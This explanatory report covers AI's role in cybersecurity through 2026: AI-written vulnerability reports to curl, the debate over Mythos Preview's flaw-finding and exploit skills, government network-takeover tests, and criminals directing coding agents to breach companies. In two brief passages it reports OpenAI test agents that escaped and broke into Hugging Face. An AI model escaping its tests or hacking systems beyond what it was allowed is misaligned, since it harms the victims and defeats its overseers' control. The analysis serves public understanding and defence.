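curl is a free program for transferring data, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, began complaining in January 2024 about vulnerability reports that people had written with AI. They were long, polite and detailed, and they described flaws that did not exist. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI slop and that only about 5 percent described a real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, to remove the reason for sending junk. It briefly changed the place where it accepted them too, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called a mistake. The reward did not return.

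By then Stenberg had also seen AI do useful work. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the first accurate report that seemed to have come from AI, sent by Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025. A few weeks later Joshua Rogers, a researcher using an AI tool called ZeroPath, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, sent another list. These tools could check code under rare combinations of settings that older analysers never reached. Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October 2025 gives a final count of 809 reported issues, of which curl confirmed and fixed about 15 percent, or roughly 120. Few of the rest were complete inventions, and many described problems too small to bother with. Useful findings and slop arrived at the same time, so much of the difference in quality must have come from the tools and the people using them.

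In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as too dangerous for general release. Anthropic offered Stenberg access through the Linux Foundation, but he never received it, and someone else eventually scanned curl with the model and sent him the results. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that after some hours of review, his team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, he writes, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes and one was an ordinary bug.

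Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing", and he saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools. But in the same post he wrote that AI tools in general are far better at finding flaws than any older kind of analyser, and that a project that doesn't use them leaves its flaws for attackers to find.

Stenberg acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat unfair to Mythos. Other AI tools had already examined the code for eight to ten months and led to 200 to 300 fixes, so the easy problems were gone. But curl's June release still fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that AISLE found six of the 18, so the Mythos scan seems to have missed flaws that a competitor's tool could find.

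Anthropic did better in the autumn. Its new OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source programs, found a flaw that let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced it as only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high in severity, although Stenberg later judged a successful attack very difficult. On 5 November the scanner sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team accepted five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability.

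Of the 45 reports, 41 pointed to something real, but only 5 identified a vulnerability. A maintainer had to read nine reports for each vulnerability, which is worse than Heelan's 4.5. But the reports that didn't identify one were still much better than o3's false ones, and curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026.

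### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source projects, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix their software first. Anthropic published technical details of only a few flaws because describing unpatched ones helps attackers, so outsiders had to judge the overall claim from those examples.

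Most of the attention went to a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. Mythos also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, giving an attacker full control of the machine over the network. Anthropic said no person had helped after the first instruction.

According to Red Hot Cyber's *AI and Security* (2026), Hutchins was unimpressed by the OpenBSD flaw because he thought it was of a type that usually crashes a machine without giving the attacker control of it. AISLE's analysis also classifies the flaw as that type. His objection does not apply to the FreeBSD exploit, which went well beyond a crash.

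His larger argument was that old flaws survive because hardly anyone pays people to look for them, and that a better tool doesn't change the incentives. But the price of looking also matters. Ivezic (2026) reports in *AI Can Hack Everything* that Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means at least 36, each cost less than $560, not counting the time of the people who checked them. Hutchins pointed out that the $20,000 reflects the price of using the model, which may differ from the cost of running it. Even so, a software company or a well-funded attacker could afford such a search. Searching 200,000 software products at $20,000 each would cost $4 billion, however, and Ivezic expects attackers to concentrate on a few widely used ones.

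AISLE challenged the claim that Mythos was needed. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company gave the flawed FreeBSD code to eight small, cheap models, most of them free to download, and all eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the whole chain of reasoning, another recovered part of it, and one called the code robust.

AISLE gave the models the relevant function and information about where its input came from, whereas Mythos had to find the function first. One reader in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw. Fort acknowledges this limit but replies that a well-designed search system would isolate the code for the model anyway.

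Another critic proposed a test that proved more damaging. AISLE gave six of the models the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the broken code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. If a model raised false alarms at that rate on a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed, it would report the real flaw along with 666 false ones. The true rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because repaired code still looks a lot like the broken version. One of the six models made no mistakes on either version, so not all small models are bad at the second step.

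AISLE later removed the main weakness of its test. *System Over Model* reports that the company's software found the FreeBSD flaw by searching a whole codebase with small models, and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed new bugs it had found. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* describes similar work by Niels Provos, who reproduced Mythos findings with publicly available Claude models. AISLE sells such a system, so it gains if buyers believe that the model matters less than the software around it. But its confirmed findings in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and curl are public, and they make it hard to argue that only Mythos could find such flaws.

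Mythos stood out for its ability to develop exploits. AISLE's models could explain how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but AISLE did not try to run any of their ideas, and none of the models found the method Mythos had used to get round a limit on the attack's size. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding Mythos back was that it could turn flaws into building blocks and combine those into complete attacks.

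The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view from the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (range 3 to 13), compared with 2 to 3 months for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (range 1 to 5). The uncertainty is large, and the ranges overlap. Epoch AI also pointed out that some people who found the two models equal had been looking at results from an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

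Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, because Anthropic's claim about exploits has good support, but its claim about discovery was true of Mythos and largely true of other models too.

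### Breaking into a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the fourth step on simulated networks. One imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. On separate expert-level puzzles, each testing a single skill, it succeeded 73 percent of the time. It failed on a second network, which imitates an industrial site. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, took over the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the second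 in 3 of 10.

These networks were easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but that the test could not show whether it would beat good defences.

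Hutchins calculated from AISI's results that each successful takeover cost between $8,000 and $42,000, and argued that criminals could hire people for less. In flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, Davi Ottenheimer objected that no criminal could buy Mythos at any price, so the cost of cheaper models matters more.

An experiment with a free model suggests that he has a point. Ivezic reports that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a program that spread through a test network of 33 machines, using an open-weight model on a single graphics processor. Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public after the model was trained. On those, the program read the published warnings and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. Kang's group had set models much the same task in 2024, and every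 open model scored zero. But the Toronto network also had planted flaws and no active defences, and the program needed about five days to reach half of it.

In the clearest case involving a real target, OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face. This is stronger evidence than any simulation could provide. But the break-in involved hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer's agent could do.

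### Results that outsiders acted on

A finding is more credible when people with a reason to resist it accept it than when a partner praises it. HAWK, a candidate for an American digital signature standard, was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on it that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher, in about 60 hours and for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, divides the work by about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack's publication.

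No deployed system used HAWK, and the weakness was in its mathematics rather than in software, so nobody was in danger. But HAWK's designers understood the scheme better than anyone and had a strong incentive to look for a mistake in the attack.

Software makers have acted on a much larger scale. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Alexander Martin (2026) also reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The Linux figure needs some caution because since 2024 the kernel's developers have listed almost any fix that might affect security as a vulnerability,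 and they were already listing hundreds a month before Mythos.

Patch counts also overstate how many ways attackers have to get in. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) accepts that Mythos is a real advance but points out that attackers can use only flaws they can reach, at a cost they are willing to pay. Many flaws are useless to someone who isn't already inside the machine. Most of the flaws AI finds in curl are in this group, since they often depend on combinations of settings that no real program would use.

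Maintainers still have to read the reports. In November 2026 Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities that his team had confirmed in curl that year. The team had refused all vulnerability reports in July to get some rest, and in late October it began handling the less serious ones in public, partly in the hope that more people would help. Stenberg wrote that the maintainers were close to their limit and that he did not expect the flood of reports to ease for several months.

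## What attackers do with AI, and what difference it makes

AI's ability to find security flaws may change little for victims if most attackers can already break into systems without it. The sceptics' best evidence is about how much attackers gain from using AI.

### The case that little has changed

In April 2026, Hutchins told Scholes that he had tried writing malware with AI models at three levels of skill. When he posed as a beginner, the malware usually didn't work. When he posed as a moderately skilled criminal, the malware used very common techniques, which security software detects best, because language models tend towards the most common answer. With his full expertise, he worked a little faster but found nothing he couldn't have found himself.

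These results support the claim that AI has not expanded what the most skilled attackers can do, but they fit less well with the claim that it has lowered the skill needed for an attack. If beginners get malware that doesn't run, AI has hardly lowered that requirement. The tests are limited because an expert pretending to be a beginner may give up sooner than a real one, and because writing malware is only one part of an attack.

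Hutchins made a broader argument in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 post on his MalwareTech blog. He points out that automated attacks are decades old, in response to vendors who claim that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. In 2003 the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and language models are slow compared with ordinary code. Attackers still do one important step by hand, getting from the first hijacked computer to the rest of the network. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do most of that too, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because their attacks already succeed without it.

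The vendors' main evidence is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer to another one or to a more powerful account. The security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest at 27 seconds. Its earlier averages were 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. Hutchins points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. But the graph he relies on starts in 2021, so only one of its four drops came before the launch. The last drop, about 40 percent, was proportionally the largest. That doesn't show that AI caused it, but a single drop before ChatGPT is too little evidence to show that AI made no difference.

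CrowdStrike measured how fast attackers moved, but not what made them faster. Tech.co's *Cyber Attacks Are 65% Faster Because of AI* used the same figures to attribute the increase to AI, and described the 27-second attack as AI-powered.

CrowdStrike also announced an 89 percent rise in "AI-enabled attacks", but elsewhere it describes the same figure as an increase in attacks "from AI-enabled adversaries". That is a different claim because it labels the attackers rather than the attacks, as the MIT and Safe Security paper did.

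Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, accepts Hutchins's advice about defence but objects to his reasoning. He points out that Hutchins trusts the 29-minute breakout time but dismisses the 89 percent figure, although both come from CrowdStrike's data. This is the weaker of his two objections, because breakout time is a measurement, while the 89 percent figure depends on whom CrowdStrike labels an AI user. His stronger objection is that Hutchins calls AI-automated attacks "extremely rare" on the basis of his own observations of criminals' systems, which nobody else can check. Critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

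*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports on a talk that Selena Larson, a researcher at the email security vendor Proofpoint, gave in Dublin on 11 November. Larson called the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better "marketing nonsense". Her team often finds AI-written malware that does something quite different from what its comments describe. A group known as TA4903, which used to send convincing emails in the name of US government bodies, now sends some with no text, or with text that doesn't match the subject line. Its fake websites have started to look alike. In August, attackers used language models to write an exploit for a chain of browser flaws, but it often misbehaved and was easy to spot.

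Larson's examples show that AI can make a competent group worse, but not how often this happens, because investigators notice AI mainly when it goes wrong. An empty email or malware full of emojis (a sign that both Hutchins and his colleague Walton look for) reveals the use of AI, while a good AI-written email looks like any other good email. Larson also accepts that AI has made attackers faster and let them run larger campaigns.

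### The amateur in Addis Ababa

Ottenheimer's best counterexample is a case that Hutchins left out. An attacker broke into a server and copied Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex onto it. The server's owner found the tools, downloaded the attacker's working directory and gave it to OALABS, a malware research group. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's instructions and the agents' actions.

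The attacker gave vague orders such as "recon this", and Claude did most of the rest, including finding weaknesses, writing exploits and collecting data. The logs show breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker also asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

The logs are unusually good evidence that attackers use AI, because they include both sides of the conversation and researchers got them through a victim instead of an AI company. They are also fairly good evidence that AI made a difference, because someone who needed that much help would probably not have broken into 14 companies alone. It is less clear how much harm the attacker did. Claude estimated what the stolen data was worth, but the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

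The case is hard to reconcile with Hutchins's result for beginners. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent can run its own code, detect that it failed and try again, so the user doesn't need to know why it failed. The attacker could also choose weak targets, which is easier than writing malware that gets past good security software.

A larger collection of logs also casts doubt on Hutchins's result for experts. Cisco Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, studied logs that attackers had left exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported the findings in August. Talos found that beginners could make tools that technically worked but could do little to improve them. Skilled attackers gained far more, and some assembled series of zero-days to disclose or sell. If that is typical, AI has also increased what the most skilled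 attackers can do.

One case in the collection falls between these extremes. An experienced bulk emailer with little programming skill had AI build a platform to handle tens of millions of addresses. The platform worked badly, and the AI spent much of its time repairing faults caused by its earlier changes. Larson would call this slop, but without AI the emailer would probably have needed to hire programmers. Talos, like OALABS, sees only attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind, so it misses the most careful groups.

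### The autumn of 2026

Hutchins published his essay just before the evidence that attackers use AI became much stronger. Around 2 October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, began finding exposed control panels of Cairn, a free program for running teams of AI agents. About two dozen belonged to people using it for crime, and he could watch them work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, describes the busiest of them, a Chinese-speaking hacker whose instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

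In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. Fagerland put the cost at roughly $5,000, or about $50 per success. Reuters itself examined the hacker's Cairn activity and identified victims from it, several of whom confirmed a problem, so the evidence doesn't depend on an AI lab or on NorForge alone.

A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, far slower than machine speed. But 100 break-ins at 23 hours each come to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, not counting the roughly 1,100 failures. Hutchins was right that speed is the wrong thing to fear, but the hacker didn't need speed because the agents' labour was so cheap. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they kept going, searched for related systems and reported getting in through one of those.

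The known harm was modest. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacked site held only product support material. Other attacks that autumn did more damage. According to Claims Journal, the Israeli security firm Gambit documented a series of attacks by AI agents that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 credit card records. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an attack on the coding platform OpenCode that affected 1.4 percent of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder, who saw the attack from the victim's side, said an autonomous model carried it out.

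On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that the agency based this on incidents at organisations in several sectors, where attackers had used agentic offensive frameworks. These frameworks are noisy, so defenders can recognise them fairly easily. That makes the NCSC's identification of AI use more believable, but it also means the agency may be missing attackers who use AI quietly.

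The NCSC said a typical attacker could already get everything the frameworks' tools offered, but it also described "an uplift in capability". Both can be true, because an agent with ordinary tools can search more thoroughly than a person would, learn from each failure and keep going at little cost. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* describes an AI-run ransomware attack, reported by the vendor Sysdig, that began with a system whose owner had not installed an available fix.

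Artex attracted the most attention of the frameworks. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned again of AI-enabled campaigns, which had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Such government warnings may draw on evidence from many investigations, but they are harder for outsiders to check than the Cairn or OALABS records.

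Japan's figures come closest to showing that AI has increased the number of attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the daily rate. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but one attack on a shared supplier can make many of its customers file reports. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though the count doesn't show this.

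### How the NCSC's view changed

The NCSC has published three forecasts about AI and cyberattacks that express probability in fixed terms. "Almost certain" means about 95 percent or more, "highly likely" about 80 to 90 percent, and "unlikely" about 25 to 35 percent.

In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. NCSC expected the largest gain to be in phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malware) by beginners, and little or no gain for anyone in moving through a network after breaking in. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones, and called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027".

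The Cairn attacks came close to contradicting that last forecast, since the hacker did almost nothing after giving the instructions. Whether they contradicted it depends on what counts as "advanced". Most of the targets were shopping websites, but some of the agents' techniques impressed Fagerland. The OALABS attacker also got more from AI than the NCSC had expected. It had predicted that AI would help beginners mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

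The third forecast, NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), followed in November and looks ahead to 2028. Alexander Martin reports that in its annual review that month, the agency called it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast is more modest than it sounds, because a single attack would fulfil it, even one that ordinary malware could have carried out equally well. On 1 December the agency went further with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its title is a claim about capability, though a much bolder one than the agency had made in 2024.

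Two statements the agency made in November seem to conflict. When it launched the annual review on the 3rd, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, it reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The difference is partly due to timing, because NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of a review of the year to 31 August, and the rise began in September. The statements were also about different things. The first compared exploitation with a record number of patches, so exploitation could have risen a little without keeping pace. The second was about attackers' methods, and many of those attacks used exposed passwords or badly configured systems instead of newly found flaws.

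AI-assisted attacks can also multiply while the total barely changes. Suppose a country has 1,000 break-ins a month, 10 of them with AI. The next month attackers use AI in 50, but they would have carried out 40 of those without it. AI-assisted break-ins have risen fivefold, while the total has risen 1 percent, to 1,010.

In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. This is a poor test because attacks can increase for other reasons. The agency handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. By the NCSC's test this rise would be evidence of AI, but the count doesn't measure AI use. The rate then held steady at about four a week until the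 agency's conference in 2026, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), even though AI models had improved a great deal. The number of Britain's most serious incidents therefore shows no clear effect of AI up to that point.

### Phishing and deepfakes

Phishing is the one part of an attack that researchers can easily study with a control group. In 2023 IBM sent test phishing emails to about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company. Of the employees who got an email written by IBM's experts, 14 percent clicked the link, compared with 11 percent of those who got one written by ChatGPT. The experts took about 16 hours to write their email, and ChatGPT took about five minutes.

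A 2024 study by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails that AI models tailored to each recipient after researching them online. The fully automated emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12 percent. With 101 participants, or only about 25 per group, the 54 percent could be off by 20 points either way, so the tie is weak evidence that AI matches the experts. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to be chance, which shows that tailoring gets more clicks, and AI makes tailoring cheap enough to do for everyone. But neither study measured how many people would have gone on to give up a password or money.

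Larson's blank emails don't contradict these results. The researchers made sure that their emails worked, whereas TA4903 apparently doesn't check.

If AI had made email fraud much more profitable, losses should have grown, but reported losses stayed roughly flat during the first two years of ChatGPT. The FBI's annual figures for business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as a boss or supplier to redirect payments, were about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. These figures exclude unreported losses and end before AI agents became common, and better defences may have hidden an increase in attempts.

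Deepfakes, which are fake audio or video of real people, have caused some very large single losses. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with faked versions of his colleagues, then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images. The employee had been suspicious of the fraudsters' first email but changed his mind after the call, so the fraud would probably have failed without the deepfake.

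Cases like Arup's are often cited alongside much weaker statistics. Onfido, which sells identity checks, reported that deepfake attempts rose by about 3,000 percent in 2023. Without the starting number, that could mean a rise from one attempt to 31. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87 percent of surveyed security professionals say they are seeing more AI-driven threats. Many will have read the same headlines, which may have influenced their answers, and a person who receives a well-written phishing email can rarely tell whether AI wrote it.

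### Attackers or defenders

*Secure, Empower, Advance*, which Google published in February 2024, argues that AI could reverse the "defender's dilemma". Defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Google expected AI to let defenders find flaws, study malware and respond to attacks on a scale that people can't manage. The company had recently reported that its Gemini model could fix 15 percent of one class of bugs found in the company's testing.

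Attackers can use AI to search for flaws too, so Google's argument holds only if defenders act on what they find before attackers do. Hutchins gives a reason to doubt that they will. If a company takes 30 minutes to shut an intruder out after an alert, and intruders need 29 minutes to spread, the intruder will spread before being shut out even if an AI system raises the alert instantly. The delay often comes from people deciding whether to disconnect something the business needs.

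David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, made a related argument in September 2026, reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal because an exploit either works or doesn't, while a defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky action. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

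Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual review said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The two views are compatible, because Chismon was writing about the present and the review about what defenders could achieve with investment. But the review's claim is hard to test, because if attackers keep winning, the NCSC can say that defenders failed to use their advantage.

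Some defenders are already using AI. A British government pilot called Project DROMOS used it to search live government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. When OpenAI's escaped test agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face turned to an openly available Chinese model after a closed model's safeguards blocked its requests.

Both had skilled staff to act on what the AI found. In May 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between systems that keep up and a large number that do not. Its advice to organisations that fall behind is still mostly to get basic security right. In November it said that good security practice would have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it had seen.
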